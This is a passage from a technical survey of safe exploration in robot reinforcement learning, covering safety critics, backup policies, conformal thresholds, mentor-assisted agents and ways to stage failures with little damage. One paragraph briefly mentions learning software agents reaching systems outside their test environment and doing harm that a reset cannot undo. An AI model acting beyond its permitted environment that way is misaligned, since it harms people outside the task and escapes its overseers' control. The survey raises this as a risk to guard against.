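The ranges cover two versions of the backup policy, except on the real robot, where the researchers tested only one. In most failures in the ordinary maze and the block-lifting task, the critic detected the danger, but too late or in a state from which the backup policy could not escape. In every failure on the real robot, the critic did not detect the hazard, so the backup policy was not triggered and a better one would not have helped.

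The discount factor and threshold also limited how far ahead these critics could detect failure. In the ordinary maze, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the check could detect an inevitable failure at most two steps ahead. On the real robot, with 0.55 and 0.05, the limit was five steps. Larger discount factors gave earlier warnings but spread high risk values over so much of the maze that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. A short horizon is acceptable for a robot that moves slowly and can stop at once, but it would be useless for the cart, which needs a second to stop from 2 m/s.

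### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A critic's errors don't average out when a policy acts on them. If the critic overestimates the risk of one action and underestimates that of another, the check rejects the first and approves the second, so the robot carries out the very action whose danger the critic has missed. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate the risk. They minimise

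α·(E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½·E_data[(Q − target)²]

The last term is the usual one, in which the target comes from the recursion. The term in brackets lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. If the policy chooses an action as often as it occurs in the data, the two effects cancel out. Otherwise, the term shifts the score by

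α·(share among the policy's choices / share in the data − 1)

Suppose the cart's policy now chooses to accelerate in 60% of cases, but only 20% of the recorded actions in this state were accelerations. With α = 0.05, the critic adds 0.1 to the estimated risk of accelerating. This addition shrinks as the cart gathers experience with accelerating. Because both averages use states from the recordings, the method raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but doesn't directly raise the risk of states the robot has never visited.

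The method has no backup policy. If the score of a proposed action is too high, the computer draws up to 100 actions from the task policy. If none of them scores low enough, the robot executes the one with the lowest score. This only helps if the task policy sometimes proposes a safe action, so it can't protect the cart if the cart's policy never brakes.

The threshold changes during training:

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − recent failure rate)

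χ is the share of episodes that the designers allow to end in failure. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold ε is 0.0002. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, ε is negative and no action passes, so the robot always takes the least risky of the 100 proposals.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the method with others, including constrained policy optimisation, a penalty for failures, and a critic that used an ensemble of networks instead of the deliberate overestimate. The new method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards.

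The researchers also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update. But when they set χ to zero, the robots still failed quite often at first. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to errors in the untrained critic, which the proof doesn't fully account for.

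### Checking between decisions

The risk can change while the robot carries out an approved action. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) therefore runs the critic in the fast control loop that moves the robot, not only when the task policy makes a decision. In its navigation task, the task policy chooses a movement of up to 3 units, which the controller divides into steps of 0.2 units. The critic checks every step, and if the risk exceeds the threshold, the controller abandons the rest of the movement and the backup policy takes over.

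A critic trained only on large movements didn't work well here because it had too little experience with small ones, so the researchers had to include more small movements in its initial training data. They also stored the part of each movement that the robot completed instead of the whole intended movement, the opposite of the relabelling in *Recovery RL*.

Zhang and colleagues compared *Bresa* with a similar method that checked only once per decision. In the navigation task, a point had to pass six obstacles while random disturbances pushed it off course. In the second task, a simulated robot arm moved a peg through a maze by touch alone. Contact with the walls was allowed, but a force above 30 newtons counted as a failure. The table gives averages over 12 training runs:

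| | Checks during each movement | One check per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 120 episodes: successes | 61.8 | 12.5 |
| Navigation: failures | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Maze, 500 episodes: successes | 81.6 | 10.5 |
| Maze: failures | 165.6 | 271.1 |

Even with the more frequent checks, a third of the maze episodes ended in failure. The large difference in successes may also depend on the settings. When the researchers varied the discount factors for the navigation task, both methods had similar numbers of successes and differed only in failures.

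In 200 further simulated attempts, the policy from the best training run succeeded 196 times and failed twice. After more training in simulation, the researchers transferred it to a real Franka arm, which completed the maze ten times out of ten without exceeding the force limit, even with extra obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick. Ten successes are encouraging, but they can't rule out frequent failures. A robot that failed in a quarter of its attempts would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row.

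### Estimating the amount of harm

If failure is unavoidable, every action has a risk of 1, so the probability of failure can't show which action would do the least damage. The critic in *FAITH* (2026) instead predicts the greatest harm that will occur. Its harm function h is negative while the robot is safe and positive when it isn't. For a humanoid near a person, for example, h is the depth to which any part of the robot enters a protected region around that person. The exact value satisfies

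Q(s, a) = max( h(s), min Q(s′, a′) )

where the minimum is over all possible next actions a′. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses the same kind of recursion, but here a network learns it from recorded steps, without a grid or a dynamics model. An action is acceptable if Q is zero or less.

The training target includes a discount factor here too:

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max( h(s), Q(s′, a′) )

This gives extra weight to the present, which can again hide an unavoidable failure. For example, let h be the distance by which the cart has passed the wall. After the cart accelerates at 1.25 m, h is −1.04 m, and even with full braking the cart would end up 0.17 m beyond the wall. With γ = 0.99, the calculation gives 0.12 m, so the state correctly counts as unsafe. With γ = 0.9, it gives −0.23 m, so the check would approve the state although a crash is certain.

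A second network, the filter, corrects the proposed action. It learns to change the action as little as possible but receives a heavy penalty if Q remains positive. If no action is acceptable, the same penalty makes the filter choose an action with little predicted harm. The task policy learns with the filter in place and receives no separate penalty for danger.

The researchers first tested *FAITH* on a simple vehicle and a simulated car, where it had no failures from starting states in which safety was possible. They then used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk near a protected region. In a harder version, it received a push at the start. Falling over did not count as a failure, but entering the region did. They compared the system with an unfiltered policy and a barrier function based on a simplified model, with different values of the constant c that limits how fast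 the robot may approach the region. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs after training:

| Method | Walking: runs without failure | Walking: reward | After a push: runs without failure | After a push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier function, c = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Barrier function, c = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.4% | 116 |
| Barrier function, c = 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
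| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, 99.95% corresponds to two failures. The barrier function with c = 1 earned almost the same reward but failed about 12 times. After a push, the learned filter was only slightly safer than the best barrier function and earned less reward, because it made the robot fall away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. In runs where every method failed, the robot entered the region by an average of 15 cm with the learned filter, 17 to 18 cm with the barrier functions, and 25 cm without a filter.

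These rates describe the trained system. The filter changes almost nothing when training begins, so it doesn't protect the robot during its first attempts. The researchers also demonstrated the controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes in place of a person. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. The researchers reported no failure rates or measurements of harm for these demonstrations, so all the numerical evidence comes from simulation.

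### When failures are rare

An estimator that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is risky, and the estimator detects 95% of risky actions and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 risky actions | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 safe actions | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. At ten decisions per second, the backup policy would interrupt the robot unnecessarily about every two seconds, and the check would miss a hazard about every half hour. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%.

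The percentage of correct decisions is a misleading measure here. The estimator in the table is right 95% of the time, but one that approved every action would be right 99.9% of the time without preventing any damage. Engineers therefore need to report missed hazards and false alarms separately, measured on the mix of actions the robot will encounter.

Rare failures also make training difficult, because most batches of data contain hardly any examples of danger. Zhang and colleagues discarded safe steps from their navigation data until at least 5% of the remaining steps were failures. This puts more failures in each batch, but it can inflate the network's risk estimates. If coasting causes a crash in one run out of fifty and an engineer discards nine out of ten safe runs, the crash rate in the remaining data is about 17% instead of 2%. The network can still rank actions correctly, but the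 engineer can no longer use its output directly as a probability.

### When the task policy changes

A critic that estimates risk under the current policy lags behind whenever that policy changes. If the policy starts taking riskier actions, the critic underestimates the risk until it has been trained on enough new steps.

Successful checks can make this worse, because they prevent the failures the critic would learn from. If the computer keeps only recent data, the critic may no longer identify dangerous states. *Recovery RL* therefore keeps its original examples of failure in the training data. On the block-lifting task, the researchers tried leaving the critic and the backup policy unchanged after initial training. Performance fell only slightly, far less than when they skipped the initial training.

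Kiemel's networks avoid this problem because they base their estimates on a fixed backup policy. *FAITH* bases its estimates on the best possible policy instead. It also kept its filter fixed while training a new task policy with it, and 99.98% of runs with the simple vehicle and all runs with the car had no failures. But the new policy had the same task as the old one, so the result doesn't show how the filter would work with a policy that visits different states.

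Engineers can also keep the task policy fixed. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) add a critic to a policy that has finished training. At moderate risk, their system changes the action slightly, and at high risk a backup policy takes over. In 100 simulated attempts to reach a target near obstacles, the collision rate fell from 70% to zero. In a large maze, it fell only from 65% to 41%. This approach protects a robot only after it has learned its task.

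### When the state is unfamiliar

Like a learned dynamics model, a risk estimator produces an output even for states unlike any in its training data, and a low risk estimate for such a state is only weak evidence that it is safe.

The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *FAITH* trains its critic using estimates of the risk of the backup policy's actions, but the robot rarely takes these actions in normal operation. *FAITH* therefore lets the backup policy control some of the training runs. Without these runs, the critic had too little data on the backup policy's actions, so the share of failure-free runs with the simple vehicle fell from 100% to 84% on average, and the results varied widely between training runs.

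Engineers can add a measure of the estimator's uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, but this measure has the same weaknesses here as in a dynamics model. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a critic that used an ensemble eventually reached almost zero failures, but a critic that deliberately overestimated risk reached that level much earlier in training.

### Setting the threshold with known failures

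Even if a network's output isn't a true probability, engineers can limit missed hazards with the calibration that Mootz and colleagues used in their maze experiment. It is based on a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The engineer collects n failures from separate runs that the network has not trained on, calculates a risk score for each, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. The probability that the check misses a new failure is then at most

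k / (n + 1)

If the new failure comes from the same source as the n known failures, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The check misses the failure only if its score is among the k lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1). With 19 known failures and the lowest score as the threshold, for example, this limit is 1/20, or 5%.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), Feldman and colleagues apply this method to unsafe behaviour that a person flags in recordings of the robot. The system compares new states with the flagged ones and marks out a region that will contain a chosen share of future errors. It raises an alarm when the robot enters this region. This is useful when nobody can write down exactly what counts as unsafe. The method also doesn't need to set aside flagged examples for calibration,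 which matters when there are only a few.

The guarantee requires the old and new failures to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This is plausible if the same policy keeps doing the same task in the same surroundings. It no longer holds if the task policy changes, somebody rearranges the room or a different person judges what is unsafe. The alarm can also break the assumption, because a robot that avoids the flagged region will visit other states and may fail in new ways. The limit is therefore at best approximate for a policy that is still learning, and engineers would have to recalibrate with new failures as training goes on.

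The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 failures the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set can make the threshold too high, and there is a 14% chance of collecting one that makes the check miss more than a tenth of future failures. As in the maze experiment, the method doesn't limit false alarms.

To guarantee that the check misses at most 1% of failures, the engineer needs at least 99 examples of failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires at least 999.

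## Whether learning to detect risk requires damage

Failures differ in damage, which means what somebody loses when a failure happens. Collecting 999 failures is easy if each one is a dropped ball, but does too much damage if each one is a broken arm.

### What counts as damage

The robot itself can break or wear out. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that a real robot's fall can also damage property or injure a bystander and, unlike a simulated fall, can't be undone with a reset. All the falls in their experiments were simulated, so their figures don't show how many falls a real Go1 would survive.

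Failure counts from real robots don't measure damage either. The surgical robot described earlier touched printed obstacles, and the arm that threw tomatoes sometimes missed the bin. These failures did little damage, and researchers have good reason to choose such tasks for experiments on real robots. Published experiments therefore probably understate the damage that the same methods would cause in a factory or a home.

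Damage can also end learning. Moldovan and Abbeel note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can't take off again after a crash. An agent can also get stuck without any damage, like a skier who descends into a valley without a lift and can't get back up. A robot with only minor damage, such as a dented cover, can go on learning.

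Training can also do harm outside robotics, because software agents learn by trial and error too. If one of them reaches systems outside its test environment, restarting training does not undo what it did there. Pausing training afterwards can limit further harm, but like a penalty for colliding, it comes too late to prevent the first incident.

### The argument that damage is unavoidable

There is a simple argument that a robot can't learn to detect danger without causing damage:

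1. A detector must distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.
2. Without prior knowledge, only experience can show which actions are dangerous.
3. Experience of dangerous actions causes damage.
4. A robot without prior knowledge therefore causes damage while it learns to detect danger.

Suppose a robot with a low battery finds two identical sockets in a wall. One charges the battery and the other destroys the robot. Nothing in the robot's past data distinguishes them, so the data are equally probable whichever socket is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate of the probability that each socket is dangerous stays at its initial 50%. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help. The robot could use an estimate of its model's uncertainty to detect that it doesn't know which socket is safe, but not to identify the safe one.

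*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which risks permanently low rewards if it tries an action, and risks missing the high rewards if it avoids it. No algorithm can guarantee a high reward in this problem without a further assumption.

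An *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually performs as well as possible in every environment of a given class. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), such an agent has to keep trying everything, so it eventually causes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, unless it loses the ability to cause that event. The proof assumes that the environment never provides near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that recognised such rewards could stop exploring. Designers who want a robot to survive therefore cannot require it to find the best behaviour in every possible environment by itself.

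### Ways out of the argument

A detector can prevent damage without recognising danger if it rejects every unfamiliar action. The robot would then use neither socket, so the detector would raise a false alarm about the safe one but the robot would do no damage. This assumes that the robot already has some safe actions and that they are still safe. If similar actions also have similar results, the robot can extend its range gradually. For example, a cart that has braked safely from 1 m/s can try 1.1 m/s next, but there is no similar intermediate step for testing a socket.

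Prior knowledge can also let a system learn to detect risk without damage, and engineers almost always have some. If the cart stops within 0.25 m from 1 m/s in an empty hall, the formula for stopping distance gives 1 m from 2 m/s. The cart can therefore learn to recognise a fatal approach to a wall without hitting one, provided that its brakes are equally strong at both speeds. The engineer also has to know that hitting a wall is bad. People may have learned this from earlier damage, so prior knowledge sometimes only spares others from repeating it. This can still prevent many losses. If a thousand robots face sockets in the same arrangement and share their data, at most one robot is lost. If the arrangement differs randomly from building to building, sharing data doesn't help.

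The claim that experiencing danger causes damage is also too strong. A simulated crash damages nothing, and a voltmeter could identify the dangerous socket without destroying the robot. Engineers can often make failures harmless, using methods the next section describes, but they then have to assume that the harmless version resembles the serious one. Plaut and colleagues mention that a person may become more careful about food after a bad but not fatal case of food poisoning, though their theory does not yet cover this kind of learning.

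Much of learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable, for example because somebody regularly resets the robot. In some results, this assumption is less visible because it is built into the measure of success, which compares the agent with a better policy only from states the agent has already reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an agent that has chosen the bad option in the "Heaven or Hell" problem counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

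Finally, the robot can ask somebody who knows which socket is safe. The argument is valid, but it therefore applies only to a robot that must try something unfamiliar, has no relevant knowledge, can't recover from a mistake and has nobody to ask. Several formal results show how much safer a robot is when one of these conditions doesn't hold.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the robot starts in a home state and that somebody may call it back at any time. The robot may explore only if a return policy could then bring it home with a sufficient probability:

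Pr(the robot gets home after the recall) ≥ q

The designers choose q. The probability accounts for both chance events and uncertainty about the robot's surroundings. A *belief* describes this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each set of dynamics that the designers consider possible.

The same return policy has to work for all these possibilities. Suppose a robot can drive into a basin with two exits, one of which is a dead end where it gets stuck. A way back certainly exists, but if the robot can't tell which exit is right, it has only a 50% chance of getting home.

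Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any sufficiently safe exploration policy exists, so no known algorithm can do this efficiently in all cases. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It replaces the possible dynamics with their average and subtracts a correction for uncertainty:

correction = Σ E[max(0, average P − P)]

The sum covers all possible next states, and P is the probability of reaching each one. Suppose the probability that a path leads the robot home, rather than leaving it stuck, is either 100% or 60%, and the robot considers both values equally likely. The average is 80% and the correction is 20 percentage points, so the algorithm uses 60%. If the designers require 70%, it rejects the path even though the average meets the requirement. Such false alarms are a drawback of using a guarantee that the computer can calculate.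 The method worked on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

The guarantee depends on the belief. If the engineer considers quicksand impossible, the calculation leaves it out. The belief must also relate conditions in different places, so that the robot can learn about a slope before driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel think safe exploration usually requires such relationships.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a test of this idea on a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain. A simulated rover that checked only whether its next move was safe soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another checked only whether it could return, and its model classed every place as reachable, including those it could not reach safely. A rover that made both checks explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

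Ensuring that a robot can return to where it started protects its ability to continue, but doesn't prevent every kind of damage. For example, a robot that has injured a person can still drive back. The designers would have to treat the injury as irreversible, which they can do only if they have anticipated it.

### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with events that nobody has listed. It describes an idealised agent that starts with many possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates using Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a number β, then looks for the policy whose worst-case return across those models is highest.

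For example, suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which an untried action is useful, 7% to one in which it wastes time, and 3% to one in which it destroys the robot. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the two most probable models, which total 97%, so it ignores the risk of destruction. With β = 0.98, it considers all three and avoids the action if any alternative has a better worst case.

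Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can let a *mentor*, a person or a known safe policy, choose the action instead. It does this whenever every option has a worst-case return of zero. Otherwise, it defers only if the mentor's return in a randomly selected model would be sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case return.

The safety proof uses the same fact that makes the sockets indistinguishable. For any event that has never happened, there is an alternative model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. No data collected before the event can rule this model out. If β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account and has no reason to cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that

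Pr(the agent is ever the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the alternative model. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to limit this risk to 1%. Letting the mentor control the robot for a while beforehand could raise w considerably.

The mentor may still cause the event, so the result is useful only if the mentor can be trusted not to. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. They also assume that the agent's list contains the true model of the world, and that a program with limited computing time could recognise the event, though nobody has to write that program. Calculating the agent's decisions is infeasible except with very simple sets of models.

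The agent avoids new events in general, including harmless ones, so it gains this protection without learning what is dangerous. It is also unlikely to do anything that the mentor would never do, which is why it matters that the mentor chooses actions instead of only watching. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have carried it out.

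### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks too rarely can still fail, even if its mentor never does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened before, the probability of getting through T steps is the product

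μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It can apply an answer to similar states because of an assumption called *local generalisation*:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and L is a constant. If two states are close, the mentor's action for one is almost as safe in the other.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps in which the agent asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is always safe. For example, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe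 in another. With L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 0.005%, and half that on average. But if the agent asks only 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about 0.001%.

The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, as is a finite VC dimension if the states are not too concentrated in a small region (both dimensions are standard measures of a class's complexity). The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. It asks for help when the current state is too far from every earlier state where the mentor, when asked, chose the action the algorithm is about to take. It also asks for help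 at random times, to test the candidates.

For a bounded range of states with n variables, the agent's additional probability of catastrophe compared with the mentor's is at most a constant times

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

and the expected number of questions is at most a constant times

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T

The additional risk over the whole run and the share of steps with a question therefore both approach zero as runs get longer. This works because the algorithm allows less distance from earlier questions when the planned run is longer.

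The 2024 paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophes, which a robot might achieve by doing nothing useful. In their 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to rewards, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows a separate path. An agent that ruins its prospects on the first step therefore loses reward on every later step, too. Under similar assumptions about the mentor's policy, the total loss of reward is at most a constant times

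T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · log T

The number of questions has the same limit without the logarithm. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both fall to zero, so the agent becomes nearly as good as the mentor and increasingly independent.

However, the limits fall very slowly when the state has many variables. The table shows the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), which determines how quickly the limit on the share of questions shrinks. It leaves out the constants, so it doesn't predict actual shares. The times assume ten decisions per second.

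| System | State variables | Factor after 28 hours | Time until the factor is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 | 10% | 28 hours |
| Pursuit between two vehicles | 4 | 25% | 32 years |
| Arm with seven joints | 14 | 63% | 3 × 10²¹ years |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two states are, which requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. If the measurements leave out the property that makes a socket dangerous, the robot may classify the situation as familiar and not ask.

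A real robot also has to be able to wait safely for the mentor's answer, because a person can't assess a situation within a tenth of a second. This is possible for an arm beside a table but not for a falling humanoid. A computer program could act as the mentor at that speed, but then someone has to show that the program is safe.

### What failure-free hours can prove

A long period without failures is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it may seem. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose an engineer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per 1,000 hours. The test must be long enough that a robot with exactly this failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

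e^(−t/1,000) ≤ 0.05

t ≥ 1,000 · ln 20 ≈ 3,000 hours

This is 125 days of continuous operation. By the same calculation, the six hours in which the real robot arm avoided a cake only rule out failure rates above about one every two hours.

The test itself may well cause damage. A robot that fails once every 2,000 hours on average easily meets the claimed failure rate, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 hours. If it fails once, the engineer needs about 4,700 hours in total to make the same claim, and after two failures about 6,300. To have a 95% chance of completing the original test without a failure, a robot must fail no more than about once every 58,000 hours on average.

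A hundred identical robots could collect the 3,000 hours in little more than a day, but such a short test would not reveal failures that develop through months of wear. The calculation is also valid only if the failure rate stays constant, which is unlikely while the task policy is still changing. Hours completed with an earlier version of the policy are only indirect evidence about the new version.

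Hours without failure are also weak evidence of a detector's accuracy, because the robot never carries out the rejected actions. If a detector rejects 500 actions and no failure follows, it may have prevented 500 collisions or none. To find out, someone has to test the rejected actions, preferably where a failure would do little damage.

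## Ways to collect failure data with little damage

Engineers need examples of failure to train a risk estimator. They can collect these in a simulator or on an older robot instead of the one they want to protect, or they can cause failures on purpose in conditions where little can break. However, these substitute failures always differ in some way from the real ones.

### Failures in a simulator

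Simulated collisions require only computing time, so Kiemel and colleagues could produce as many as they liked for their risk networks. Each simulation started in a random state with a random action, and the backup policy then took over.

The random starting states matter as much as the collisions. An arm with a working check seldom moves at full speed towards a table 10 cm away, so recordings of its normal operation would contain few such states. Once trained, the backup policy still collided in 6 to 9% of episodes with random starting states, so the data for the risk networks probably contain a similar share of collisions, or slightly more because the first action is random.

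Generating these data in simulation puts no real robot at risk. Damage can occur later, when the network allows an action because the simulated arm would have escaped, but the real arm does not escape.

### Failures of other robots

Accident logs from robots already in use could help protect the next robot, but that robot may move differently. A worn joint or a weak battery changes which actions lead to a fall, even though the fall itself looks the same.

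Suppose engineers have crash records from twenty carts with different brakes. A critic trained on all the records together may learn something like an average stopping distance, which is too short for a cart with weak brakes. It would be better to learn how to identify a cart's brakes from a few examples. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, use a technique called meta-learning for this:

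θᵢ = θ − α·∇Lᵢ(θ)

choose θ to minimise L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + …

Here θ stands for the critic's weights and Lᵢ for its error on the data from robot i. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in which this error grows, and α sets the size of the correction. The algorithm searches for weights that give a small error after one correction on each robot's data, instead of weights that fit all robots at once. Engineers then correct the critic with a small amount of data from the new robot and pair the corrected critic with a backup policy, as in *Recovery RL*.

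All the tests took place in simulation. In two of them, HalfCheetah and Ant had to run with one unpowered joint, which differed between data sets. The critic for HalfCheetah learned from four older data sets, each with about 400,000 steps and 14,000 failures. The three data sets for Ant had about 113,000 failures each. An ordinary learning algorithm without protection had produced these data sets.

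The method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier algorithms, without slowing the robots down. The advantage was clearest for HalfCheetah and Ant. In two navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the data together did almost as well. Luo and colleagues suspect that the same behaviour was safe in most versions of those tasks, so there was less to adapt to.

But the new robot also had to fail before the protected training began. HalfCheetah first took 40,000 random steps, and its head touched the ground in about 2,400 of them. For Ant, the number was 11,200. A robot can lie on the ground for many steps, so there were fewer separate falls than these numbers suggest. HalfCheetah performed almost as well with a quarter of the data, which would still include about 600 steps with its head on the ground. With an eighth, it performed noticeably worse.

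Old logs can reduce the number of new failures a robot needs to learn from, but in these tests robots still needed some. The logs also have to come from robots with the same sensors and the same kinds of actions, which rules out most accident reports written by people.

### Failures staged on purpose

If no suitable logs exist, engineers can cause failures deliberately. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this before they trained *Recovery RL*. In the navigation tasks and on the real surgical robot, a simple controller started from a random position and steered towards the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting tasks, the controller guided the gripper towards the block and added random disturbances once it was close, so the gripper was likely to topple something.

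Zhang and colleagues used short random movements for the arm with the peg. The movements started in five areas of the simulated maze, and the computer varied their direction and the stiffness of the arm. The table shows how many steps each group recorded and how many of them included a failure:

| Study | Task | Robot | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Maze | Simulated | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
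| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Maze from camera images | Simulated | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Lifting a block | Simulated | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Lifting a block beside a moving arm | Simulated | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Avoiding printed obstacles | Real | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Navigation | Simulated | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
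| Zhang and colleagues | Peg in a maze | Simulated | 50,000 | 6,034 | 12.1% |

Only the surgical robot was at risk. Its arms are delicate and expensive, which is one reason researchers use it to test safe learning. Staging the collisions let the researchers decide when and where the robot touched the obstacles, whereas a learning robot collides without warning. A neural network produced the contact labels by estimating from the robot's readings and joint positions whether it was touching anything. If that network misses a light contact, the safety critic learns to rate the movement as safe.

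Staged failures can also be too similar. Thananjeyan and colleagues write that the examples should ideally include many ways to fail, but a controller that always heads for the nearest obstacle produces mostly direct approaches. A critic trained on them may not recognise an instrument that brushes an obstacle sideways on its way to a target. During later training on the surgical robot, the critic missed the hazard before every failure. The staged data may have been too narrow, but the critic's short horizon could also explain this.

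It is unclear how many failures a critic needs. For lifting a block, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000. If failures were as common in the smaller set as in the larger one, only about 18 of its steps contained a failure. When staging failures on a real robot, it is therefore better to start with a few and test whether more improve the critic.

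Staged failures are easy to overlook in published results. In the navigation task of Zhang and colleagues, the robot failed only 1.1 times on average during training, but the critic had already learned from 5,000 failures. In the peg task, there were 6,034 failures before training and about 166 during it. Staged failures do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they could cause most of the damage before the count of training failures begins.

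### Making each failure cheaper

Some researchers accept real failures and use a robot that can survive them. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) let a small drone fly into objects 11,500 times. They labelled images from shortly before each crash as dangerous and earlier images from the same flight as safe. After training on these images, the drone could fly through cluttered rooms. This method works because a light drone with a replaceable hull does little damage to itself or a wall, but it would be clearly unsuitable for a lorry.

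Engineers can also change the surroundings to reduce damage. According to Kiemel, it is common to attach two-legged robots to a support frame that catches them when they lose their balance. Foam obstacles can similarly protect an arm or a cart in a collision. The foam doesn't affect whether the cart reaches the obstacle, so the collision label is as accurate as it would be with a concrete wall. But if the detector uses camera images, it may learn to recognise foam. A support frame can also distort the data if it steadies a robot that would otherwise have fallen.

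Sometimes failure data can be collected without a real obstacle. In a second experiment with the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues replaced the printed obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. The robot failed if the tip of its instrument entered this zone, where it touched nothing. They recorded 10,000 steps to train the critic, and *Recovery RL* again did better than the two methods they compared it with.

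The cart could learn about walls in the same way. An engineer could draw a line on the floor 1.5 m in front of the wall and count every crossing as a crash. If the cart crosses the line at 2 m/s and starts to brake a tenth of a second later, it stops 30 cm before the wall, so it can collect failures at full speed without hitting anything. This is probably the best substitute for real crashes when the hazard depends only on position and movement, because the cart's dynamics are real. However, this method provides no data on what happens during contact, such as whether a block topples or a glass breaks.

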